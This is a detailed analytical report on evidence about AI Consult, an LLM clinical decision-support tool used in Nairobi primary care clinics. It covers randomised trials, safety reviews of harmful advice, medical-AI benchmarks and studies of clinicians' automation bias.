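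The figures depend on the judgement of one clinician, who graded the model's answers and may have been swayed by them. Like the model, the clinician saw only coded data, without the doctors' free-text notes. A general practitioner (GP) might have explained in those notes why a risky combination of drugs was the best option for a patient, and both the model and the reviewer would have missed it. Normand and colleagues had found that they couldn't use past decisions as the standard either, because patients' medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of the medication reviews that had recorded a problem and after 30.2% of those that had recorded none.

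No GP used the tool, so even a perfect score on these records wouldn't show that GPs would make fewer errors with it. Some would already have known about the problem, and others would have dismissed the warning or followed a wrong suggestion. Penda's clinicians failed to act on many valid alerts in the first month. Normand and colleagues therefore call for larger studies of such systems in practice.

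## Do patients do better?

The 2025 study at Penda counted errors in medical records. Four days after it ended, Agweyu and colleagues began a randomised trial of nearly the same tool, in which they tracked patient outcomes. They found no clear difference in outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not.

### What the trial measured

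The trial ran in 16 Penda clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and each belonged to the group of the clinician who saw them. The researchers left out people who came for routine visits such as vaccinations and people who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. The second exclusion removed some of the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous.

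Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Neither the assistants nor the patients knew who had been in which group. When a problem came up, two physicians from a panel of six Kenyan family doctors independently decided whether it was a treatment failure and whether it was related to the original complaint. If they disagreed, a third decided.

"Treatment failure" included returning to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems ranging from an inappropriate prescription or a missed diagnosis to death. The month before the trial began, its sponsor, the global health non-profit PATH, published a summary titled *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025). The summary already names return visits and emergency care as the target outcome and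 gives the days of the two phone calls, so the researchers chose this outcome before seeing the data.

Combining events gives researchers more cases to compare, but it counts a second visit for a lingering cough as much as a death. The measure also misses most wrong prescriptions, because the panel judged only events that emerged during follow-up, and patients who recover after an unnecessary antibiotic have little to report. In the 2025 study, raters found an inappropriate medicine in more than half of visits. If the trial had counted all of those, its failure rate would have been far above 2%.

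### Why the raw rates and the adjusted result disagree

The main analysis covers 9,347 patients and excludes those the researchers lost touch with and those whose care several clinicians shared. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it, so by these counts patients did very slightly worse with the tool.

The trial's main statistical result, by contrast, favours the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure (the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not) were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it. Because failures were so rare, this means the risk was about 23% lower. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may also have had no effect.

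The two results can differ because the share of patients who saw a clinician with the tool varied by clinic. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw one without it and 1,088 with it. In the 2025 study, Penda drew the two groups separately within each clinic, but Agweyu and colleagues don't describe doing this. Some clinics may have patients who are more likely to need further care whoever treats them. If a larger share of the tool's group comes from those clinics, that group could have more failures even if the tool helps.

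An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

In each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower with the tool than without it. But the overall failure rate is higher with the tool, because three quarters of the tool's patients come from the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

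The adjusted analysis largely avoids the problem by accounting for which clinic each patient attended. It also accounts for differences between clinicians, so a busy clinician whose patients often come back has less influence on the result. This makes 0.77 a better estimate than the raw comparison. But the trial recorded only 196 failures among 103 clinicians, fewer than two per clinician, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. When Agweyu and colleagues also adjusted for factors such as the patient's age and diagnosis and the clinician's experience, the odds ratio moved to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03).

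They also report that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 separate estimates would be, because the model pulls each clinic's result towards the average for all of them.

Public accounts of the trial give different figures. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a story from the US public radio network NPR, reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the University of Birmingham's press release, gives the raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. A reader could conclude from the 23% figure that the tool probably helped, or from the raw rates that it made no difference. The trial had too few treatment failures to show which conclusion is right.

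### How large a trial would it take?

The researchers calculated that they would need about 9,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The result is weak evidence against an effect that large. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

Halving treatment failures was an ambitious target. In the 2025 study, the tool and the coaching together reduced treatment errors by 13%. If treatment failures fell by the same proportion, the rate would drop from 2% to about 1.74%. Detecting that drop would take roughly 130,000 patients, based on a standard sample-size formula and the trial's own allowance for clustering. Detecting even a true reduction of 23% would take about 40,000. The researchers planned the trial before the earlier results were available, so they could not have used them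 to set a more realistic target.

The result is imprecise mainly because Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to find a bigger effect, as they acknowledge. They also attribute the imprecision to a failure rate that was "lower than anticipated", but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, just what they had planned for.

Hospitalisation and death are clearer signs of harm than a return visit, but they are much rarer. In an analysis the researchers added later, 17 patients without the tool and 14 with it were hospitalised or died. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94. That range is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds to nearly double the odds. The reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

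After the trial's first safety meeting, PATH hired two outside academics to work out how many more patients the trial would need to study serious events properly. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000. The team decided that such a large trial was impractical and did not extend this one.

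A small benefit could still be worthwhile because the model costs only about four US cents per patient to run. If the tool really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, or one in 200, each prevented failure costs about $8 in model fees. That excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software, and any extra time clinicians spend on it.

Combining several smaller trials could help if they test similar tools. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2026, but both tested chatbots, one of them for moving patients from primary care to specialists. Their results would be of little use in judging a tool that checks a clinician's work.

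### Better ratings, but few other changes

The family doctors also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. They rated records from the tool's group higher, with odds ratios for a better rating of 1.74 for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes. None of the three differences is likely to be due to chance. With an odds ratio of 1.7, if half of the records without the tool reached a given rating, about 63% would reach it with the tool.

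This trial result supports the main finding of the 2025 study, with different raters and a different funder, the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing the trial or analysing the results.

The improvement was much harder to find when the researchers looked at particular conditions:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
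| Correct antibiotic decision in patients with a fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| Antimalarial given after a negative test or no test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in children under five who were assessed | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Some of the groups are too small to rule out a useful improvement, but the blood pressure comparison includes more than 5,000 adults and shows no sign of one.

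Spending on antibiotics did fall slightly, by an adjusted average of 15 cents per patient from about $3.85. This saving was larger than the cost of running the model. Clinicians in both groups prescribed antibiotics to a similar share of patients with a fever, so Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians with the tool may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. They also note that the spending analysis included every patient, not just those with a fever, so it could detect a smaller change. The University of Birmingham is more definite and credits "more cost-conscious prescribing choices". But the researchers added the spending analysis after the trial and compared several categories of medicine, so the saving needs confirming.

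Unexpectedly, clinicians classed fewer adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes with the tool (50%) than without it (54%), an odds ratio of 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98). This could mean that clinicians with the tool were missing people who needed a test. Agweyu and colleagues suggest instead that the LLM recognised some patients as already having diabetes, so clinicians no longer recorded them as only at risk.

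The published numbers give this explanation little support. The gap is about 130 people, but 33 people were diagnosed with diabetes without the tool and 32 with it. The explanation could still be right if those counts leave out people with an older diagnosis. The gap could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many outcomes and did not correct for that. Either way, few people were affected, because clinicians tested only 5% to 6% of the patients they classed as at risk.

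Consultations in the trial lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the 2025 study clinicians with the tool took more than three minutes longer. The trial's result is better for patients waiting to be seen, but it may also mean that clinicians made less use of the advice because they weren't ranked on how they used it.

### What patients reported

In the trial, 826 patients answered questions about their visit, and the median satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 in both groups. Since the tool appears only on the clinician's screen, this mainly shows that it did not make the consultation less satisfying.

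The 2025 study also tracked whether patients reported recovering, using the phone calls Penda routinely makes eight days after a visit. Among patients who answered, 3.8% in the tool's group said they felt no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups were also almost equally likely to make an unplanned return to Penda (6.0% and 6.2%), see a pharmacist, or go to another clinic without a referral.

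Only about 39% of patients answered the call, and they may have been doing better or worse than those who didn't. Korom and colleagues therefore treat these results as exploratory. They also note that the study was too small to detect a difference of this size.

Korom and colleagues also found that 7.9% of patients who had received a medicine the raters judged inappropriate later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicines. The two groups may have had different illnesses, but the researchers suspect that some patients go elsewhere because they didn't get the drug they wanted.

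If so, further visits are an awkward measure of a tool that discourages unnecessary prescriptions. Suppose a clinician follows a sound warning and doesn't prescribe an antibiotic for a patient's cold. The patient may still be coughing a week later and go back to ask for one. The trial's panel might then have recorded the unresolved symptoms as a treatment failure, even though the clinician had made the right decision.

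### Do better notes mean better care?

In the study in Kano, Nigeria, physicians examined the same patients as the health workers, which allows a closer look at how ratings differ from care. The study can't show whether patients recovered faster, because the workers' plans didn't affect treatment.

The on-site physicians found something wrong with 64% of the workers' original plans. After the LLM's comments, the figure was about one percentage point lower, which could be chance. Fewer plans left out a necessary medicine (down 2.5 points from 38%) or care instructions (down 2.2 points from 41%). But workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless, about ten per 100 patients instead of eight. When physicians compared the two plans for possible harm, they saw no difference about half the time, and otherwise preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original.

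Abaluck and colleagues asked academic physicians to review the plans of just 59 patients. They had picked patients whose original plan the on-site physician considered especially harmful, or whose rating had changed a lot after the LLM's comments. This makes the 59 unusual, but both sets of physicians judged the same plans:

| | Academic physicians: original plans, and change after the LLM's comments | On-site physicians: original plans, and change after the LLM's comments |
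|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63%, down 16 points | 93%, down 4 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50%, down 13 points | 90%, down 5 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20%, down 8 points | 47%, down 7 points |

All three improvements were statistically significant in the academic physicians' ratings, but none was in the on-site physicians' ratings. The on-site estimates are imprecise because there were so few patients, and the two results for long-term harm are close. The disagreement is clearer in individual cases, where the two groups agreed on whether a plan risked short-term harm barely more often than chance would predict (kappas of 0.03 and 0.06).

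Much of the difference seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. In one published example, a patient with a painful joint had a blood pressure of 163/107, and the worker planned to give naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The LLM's advice was to measure the pressure again, treat it if it was still high, and consider whether naproxen was safe. The researchers had instructed the model to give high blood pressure low priority, but its advice still put blood pressure first.

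The academic physicians gave more credit for this sort of advice than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians had more training, so they may have had a better sense of the long-term risks. Or the on-site physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that they would keep taking the tablets. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. The difference therefore doesn't show that well-written notes misled the academic physicians, who may have been right about the value of treating blood pressure.

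The laboratory tests are not subject to this dispute over judgement, but they cover only three conditions. Of the extra tests for urinary infection and anaemia in patients whose status was known, 36 were for people without the condition and two were for people who had it. For malaria, workers dropped 22 unnecessary tests and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the LLM had given sound advice to make sure the malaria test was positive before giving treatment, but the worker made the plan worse by removing the test and leaving the malaria drug in.

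The tests also show why agreement with a physician doesn't prove that care is good. Of 49 patients with anaemia, the workers would have tested four under their original plans and five under their revised ones. The physicians tested four.

### Which errors matter to patients

To help the physicians in Kano estimate harm, Abaluck and colleagues worked out how much healthy life patients lose on average from various mistakes. A child given an unnecessary antibiotic loses about five hours. A child in septic shock who isn't given the right antibiotics loses about 28 years, or nearly 50,000 times as much.

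A tool could therefore prevent many errors of the first kind and barely change patients' outcomes, or do a lot of good by preventing very few of the second. For the same reason, average effects are hard to estimate. By the physicians' ratings, the LLM's comments saved an average of 147 hours of healthy life per patient, but the 95% interval runs from about 840 hours saved to 545 hours lost.

Many patients in primary care have illnesses that clear up by themselves. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the Penda trial, told the University of Birmingham that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. This is a reasonable explanation for the trial's result, but the result would be the same if the better ratings mostly reflected better notes. The trial would also have missed some benefits. Avoiding a needless antibiotic helps slow resistance,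 which mostly benefits other people, and controlling blood pressure prevents strokes years later.

A 14-day trial could miss a large benefit, as a case that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, described to NPR shows. She saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. AI Consult showed a yellow alert because his heart rate was high and suggested that she check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home. If she had, and his cold had cleared up within two weeks, the trial would probably have recorded no treatment failure.

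## How often is the advice harmful, and do clinicians stop it?

Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice from AI Consult in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians put at least part of that advice into the final record in 67 of the 115 visits, so they kept it out entirely in fewer than half.

Agweyu and colleagues drew these visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to get advice from AI Consult. Clinicians used it in 47% of visits, and the review covers only those in which they chose the prompt for a full consultation. For each visit, a Kenyan physician compared the clinician's notes from before the advice, the model's first answer and the final record. A second physician independently checked a random tenth of the records. Penda recruited the 30 reviewers, and two of the four physicians who set the reference answers for their training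 worked there, although Agweyu and colleagues describe the panel as independent.

### What was wrong with the advice

The reviewers rated 37 of the 115 cases as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine (54 cases), followed by failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis (37), a wrong diagnosis (17) and an unsafe dose (6). Some answers had more than one problem. In one visit, the clinician followed the model's advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. In another, the clinician overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient.

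Reviewers also found hallucinations, meaning invented or clinically inaccurate statements, in 50 answers (3.4%). The model took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although readings run lower in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. A clinician would notice the first mistake immediately. But at least 65 of the 115 harmful answers contained no hallucination, and harmful advice such as a needless antibiotic is harder to notice because it looks much like ordinary advice.

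Agreement with guidelines was not much protection against harm either. The reviewers judged 1,455 of the answers to be at least mostly in line with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the harmful answers must have been among them. This can happen when a model correctly applies the guideline for a chest infection to a patient who has something else.

Agweyu and colleagues later audited the 37 cases rated as major and concluded that many were judgement calls. One reviewer had contributed 10 of them. Most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already written down, rather than a new harmful suggestion.

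In any of the 67 records where the clinician had already planned the wrong treatment and the model approved it, the tool failed to catch an error but probably did not introduce one. The tool therefore probably introduced fewer than 67 errors, but the audit covered only the major cases and can't show how many fewer.

### Errors removed and errors added

The clinicians' own notes were a much larger source of risk than the model. Reviewers found a safety concern in 547 of the 1,469 records (37%) as written before any advice, and in 137 of them the possible harm was severe or life-threatening.

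The advice removed or reduced the risk in 118 records. According to the review's abstract, it "fully mitigated" the risk in all 118, and these were 12.1% of the records that clinicians amended. Both statements can't be right, because 118 is 21% of the 552 amended records. The full text gives the correct breakdown. The advice removed the risk completely in 67 records (12.1% of 552) and partly in the other 51. By coincidence, the number of records that incorporated harmful advice is also 67.

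| Effect on the final record | Advice that addressed an existing risk | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 67 | 25 |
| Partial | 51 | 42 |
| None | 362 | 48 |

Counting full and partial effects together, the advice made about 1.8 records safer for each record that incorporated harmful advice (118 ÷ 67). The ratio is 2.7 if only full effects are counted. A stricter count, which compares only the risks that disappeared completely with all the records that incorporated any harmful advice, gives a ratio of exactly 1.

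The table also shows that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice, but on only about 25% of the advice that would have reduced a risk. (Agweyu and colleagues give 22% for the second figure, apparently because they divide by all 547 records with a concern.) They call for more research into the reason for this difference. It may arise partly because the model sometimes endorses a mistake, as their audit found. Clinicians "follow" that advice by leaving the notes alone, but they have to change the notes to follow a correction. Clinicians may also find it hard to recognise wrong advice.

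Even the ratio of 1.8 does not establish a net benefit, because it counts each record once, whether the advice removed a needless cough syrup or left out a dangerous diagnosis. One answer with major gaps did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with lower right abdominal pain, which can be a sign of a life-threatening ectopic pregnancy. Patients would be worse off overall if the average harmful recommendation that got through did more than 1.8 times as much damage as the average removed risk would have done.

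It is also unclear whether either kind of change affected anyone's health. Penda's clinical quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice and found no patient who had been harmed. That is reassuring, but 67 cases are too few to rule out rare harm. Even if the advice had seriously harmed one patient in 25, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no harm in a group that size. Patients who got worse and went to another clinic might also be missing from Penda's records. The review did not establish how many of the 118 patients whose records became safer would otherwise have been harmed.

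The study also had no comparison group. Clinicians pressed the button partway through a visit, so some would have corrected their notes anyway. Reviewers credited a change to the model if it matched the advice and differed from the earlier notes, so they may have credited the model with some of those corrections. In 13 other records, clinicians introduced a new risk with a change unrelated to the advice.

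Given those limits, the break-even calculation from the start of this report gives only a rough idea of where such a tool would help. If we pessimistically assume that all 67 harmful changes happened in the 922 records that initially had no safety concern, clinicians improved 22% of the risky records and made 7% of the others riskier. At those rates, the tool makes more records safer than riskier only if more than about 25% of them are risky at the start.

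Penda's 37% is above the 25% break-even point, but only 14% of the notes that reviewers graded as high quality raised a concern. If the clinicians who write such notes responded to the advice in the same way, the tool would add more risks to their records than it removed. The real break-even point is probably below 25%, since some of the 67 records seem to have contained the error already.

### Red alerts in the 2025 trial

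For the trial of version 2, the panel of six family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the model's red responses. They rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate (4.2% in total), and 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%.

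It would be easy to take that last figure to mean that clinicians usually accepted bad advice. The counts in the trial's flow diagram show that they mostly failed to act fully on good advice:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 |
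| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **All advice** | **195** | **573** | **232** |
| Clinician's response unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 |

Clinicians followed only part of the advice or none of it in 701 of the 716 unjustified responses, and followed it fully in the other 15. The panel rated exactly 15 of the fully followed responses as neutral or worse, so these are probably the same cases.

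The panel was strict about partial responses, accepting only 86 of 573 as justified. In 339 of them, the panel had rated the advice below "definitely safe and appropriate", so leaving out the doubtful part would sometimes have been sensible. Some clinicians may also have had good reasons they didn't write down, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. The 71.6% is therefore a better guide to how much useful advice went unused than to how often clinicians made dangerous decisions.

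The table also shows that clinicians at least partly followed 25 of the 42 unsafe responses (60%). This is close to the 58% in the 2024 review, even though the tool had changed a great deal in between.

Clinicians distinguished somewhat between good and bad advice. They rejected 40% of the unsafe responses outright, compared with 22% of those the panel considered definitely or mostly safe. But they were about as likely to follow unsafe advice in full (9 of 42) as safe advice (180 of 918). These percentages are rough because only 42 responses were unsafe, but they give little support to the idea that clinicians reliably catch the tool's mistakes.

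The 4.2% and the 7.8% from 2024 do not show that version 2 gives safer advice, because the two panels used different scales. The trial's panel also reviewed only red responses, not green or yellow ones, though yellow responses also contain advice that clinicians can follow. Version 2 may still be safer, because it has detailed instructions about local practice, and Agweyu and colleagues found that inappropriate advice from version 1 often involved tests or medicines that Penda's clinics did not have.

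The green responses may matter most. In the 2024 review, most of the major cases involved an omission, such as approving a mistake in the clinician's notes. In version 2, a mistaken plan gets a green checkmark if the tool detects no problem with it. A panel that reviews only red alerts can't find these errors.

### Do newer models give safer advice?

GPT-4o, the model behind both reviews, is now several generations old. For newer models, the best evidence comes from tests on written cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much taking or omitting each one could harm the patient. An LLM then compared each system's plan with the ratings.

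The current results, from 2026, cover 20 LLMs and four commercial tools made for clinicians. Following a system's plan exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools, which look up medical references before they answer, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

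One case involves a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her doctor asks whether she can continue. GPT-5.5's advice was to stop the next dose, contact her cancer specialist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice was to go ahead with the next infusion, more slowly and with drugs to prevent another reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

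More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the plan left out something the patient needed, rather than advice to do something dangerous. If a takeover system leaves out a vital test, nobody orders it, but a clinician using a safety net may have ordered the test already, so the omission does harm only when both miss it. The rates in this benchmark therefore probably overstate how often a tool in AI Consult's role would cause harm.

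The rates may also be too high for other reasons. The grading program often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The cases are also harder than most primary care visits. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rates as the frequency of harm in real care.

Figures for individual models are easier to find for the benchmark's first version, from December 2025. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* gives 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.5 for GPT-5. The researchers have since revised the benchmark, so a newer model's lower rate on the current version doesn't show that it is safer.

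A more recent comparison, Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, includes some of the latest models. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 73.5, but the test can't reliably distinguish it from the next four models, which include GPT-6 Astra at 68.8. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B scores −116.6, worse than escalating every patient's case. Cortico published the benchmark itself, and the scores are not rates of harmful advice, but they suggest that choosing a leading model over a small, older one matters far more than choosing among the leaders.

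None of these tests uses African patients. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study with invented Kenyan cases, is more favourable to LLMs than earlier work that warned of unsafe advice. It also cites a similar study in Rwanda, in which models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, though a model with a high average score can still give a few dangerous answers.

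Wu and colleagues also tested what doctors do with a strong model. They asked 101 American generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each: two with no AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they left out many appropriate suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, including the mistaken ones, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's answers alone. In these cases, leaving out good advice lowered their scores more than accepting the bad advice would have.

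That result may not carry over to a safety net, because a safety net reads the clinician's reasoning before it gives advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave 21 models a case together with a clinician's mistaken reasoning, and measured how often the models repeated the harmful next steps in it. GPT-5, in its "High" setting, repeated 59.3% of the steps that could cause mild harm and 25.9% of those that could cause death. Most of the models also repeated a smaller share of the steps as the possible harm became more serious.

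The mistakes in this experiment were deliberate, so the percentages don't show how often a wrong diagnosis misleads the model in a clinic. But they fit what Agweyu and colleagues found in their audit, where the model often endorsed an error already in the notes instead of catching it.

Models were less consistent about the most dangerous steps. The 21 models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps at least some of the time, but only 5.3% consistently. Running each check several times and keeping the majority answer could therefore avoid many of these errors. This would cost several times as much, but Penda's model fees are low.

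## Why do clinicians accept wrong advice?

In both safety reviews at Penda, clinicians followed at least part of about 60% of the advice that physicians later judged harmful or unsafe. The clinicians had the patient in front of them and could have ignored the model. Researchers usually attribute this to automation bias, but the term describes the pattern without explaining it, and there are several possible explanations.

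One explanation comes from aviation. Planes with autopilots still crashed, partly because crews grew complacent and imperfect guidance impaired their decisions. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

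Medical researchers later found the same tendency with software much simpler than an LLM. In one study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Goddard and colleagues published their systematic review of automation bias more than a decade before Penda introduced AI Consult, so the tendency can't depend only on how LLMs write.

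### What might be going on

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort, and a machine's answer makes that effort seem unnecessary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. A clinician can confirm in seconds that a blood pressure reading is missing, but may have to examine a child again to check a model's advice that the child's cough doesn't need an antibiotic.

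Some of this trust is reasonable. The panel in the 2025 trial rated 4.2% of AI Consult's red responses as unsafe, or about one in 24. A clinician who has read 23 acceptable responses has good grounds to expect another, and checking each one thoroughly would take time from other patients. But a clinician who accepts responses out of habit will also accept the unsafe ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that deliberately built up this kind of trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Penda's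 clinical officers have less training than these radiologists and cover a much wider range of problems.

A second possible cause is that LLMs write fluently. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports warnings from viewpoint and survey papers that this fluency may lead people, especially less experienced learners, to accept answers too early.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

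When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the brief answer. With the ranked list, they agreed with the wrong first choice 80% of the time. This suggests that persuasive argument is not the main danger, since the step-by-step format makes the fullest argument but did not mislead the most people. A list of alternatives may look more careful than it is because it resembles the way doctors normally work through a case.

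These percentages rest on very few cases. GPT-4 got four of the 20 cases wrong in the step-by-step format, five in the brief format and seven in the ranked list (counting its first choice). The sets of wrong answers differed, so the ranked list may have failed on cases where radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided. The experiment is weaker evidence for any rule about lists than against the simple rule that longer explanations mislead more.

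Time pressure and fatigue are also plausible causes. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the public registration of a trial in Pakistan, lists both, along with financial incentives that reward speed. According to an editorial reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, time pressure is likely to worsen errors from automation bias.

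Time pressure probably pushes clinicians toward whichever choice takes less work, which does not always mean accepting the advice. With the 2025 version of AI Consult, clinicians could dismiss a red alert with one click, but to follow the advice they had to go back and edit the record. Haste should have led them to ignore more warnings, both correct and incorrect. In the later trial, clinicians could copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, which made accepting them quicker.

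The Lahore registration also proposes diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, in which each party relies on the other to catch mistakes. Developers can defend an imperfect tool by pointing out that the clinician has the final say, and clinicians may take less care because they know the tool will check their work. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, similarly notes that human review of AI output depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

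How much this matters depends on how often clinicians act on the warnings. Suppose they make 20 errors in every 100 plans on their own, and a tool flags 70% of errors. If they act on every warning, six errors remain, so they could become much more careless before patients were worse off. But in the 2024 review, Penda's clinicians acted on only about a quarter of the advice that addressed a real risk. At that rate, the tool would remove 3.5 of the 20 errors. If clinicians relied on the check enough to make 25 errors in their first plans, about 20.6 would remain, slightly more than with no tool.

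Researchers would struggle to distinguish this explanation from a loss of vigilance, because both lead to less checking. The difference still matters to managers, because rest and shorter queues might help a tired clinician but wouldn't do much for one who believes that checking is now the software's job.

### The trial with planted errors

The Pakistani trial tested whether physicians trained in AI would still follow wrong advice when they were free to ignore it. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional diagnostic resources. All had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can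 do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers.

The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged and 22 to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the registration, the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but a trained doctor should be able to spot them. The cases came in random order so that nobody could detect a pattern. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

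| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Both differences are too large to be explained by chance. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the physicians given the planted errors did not consult it more often.

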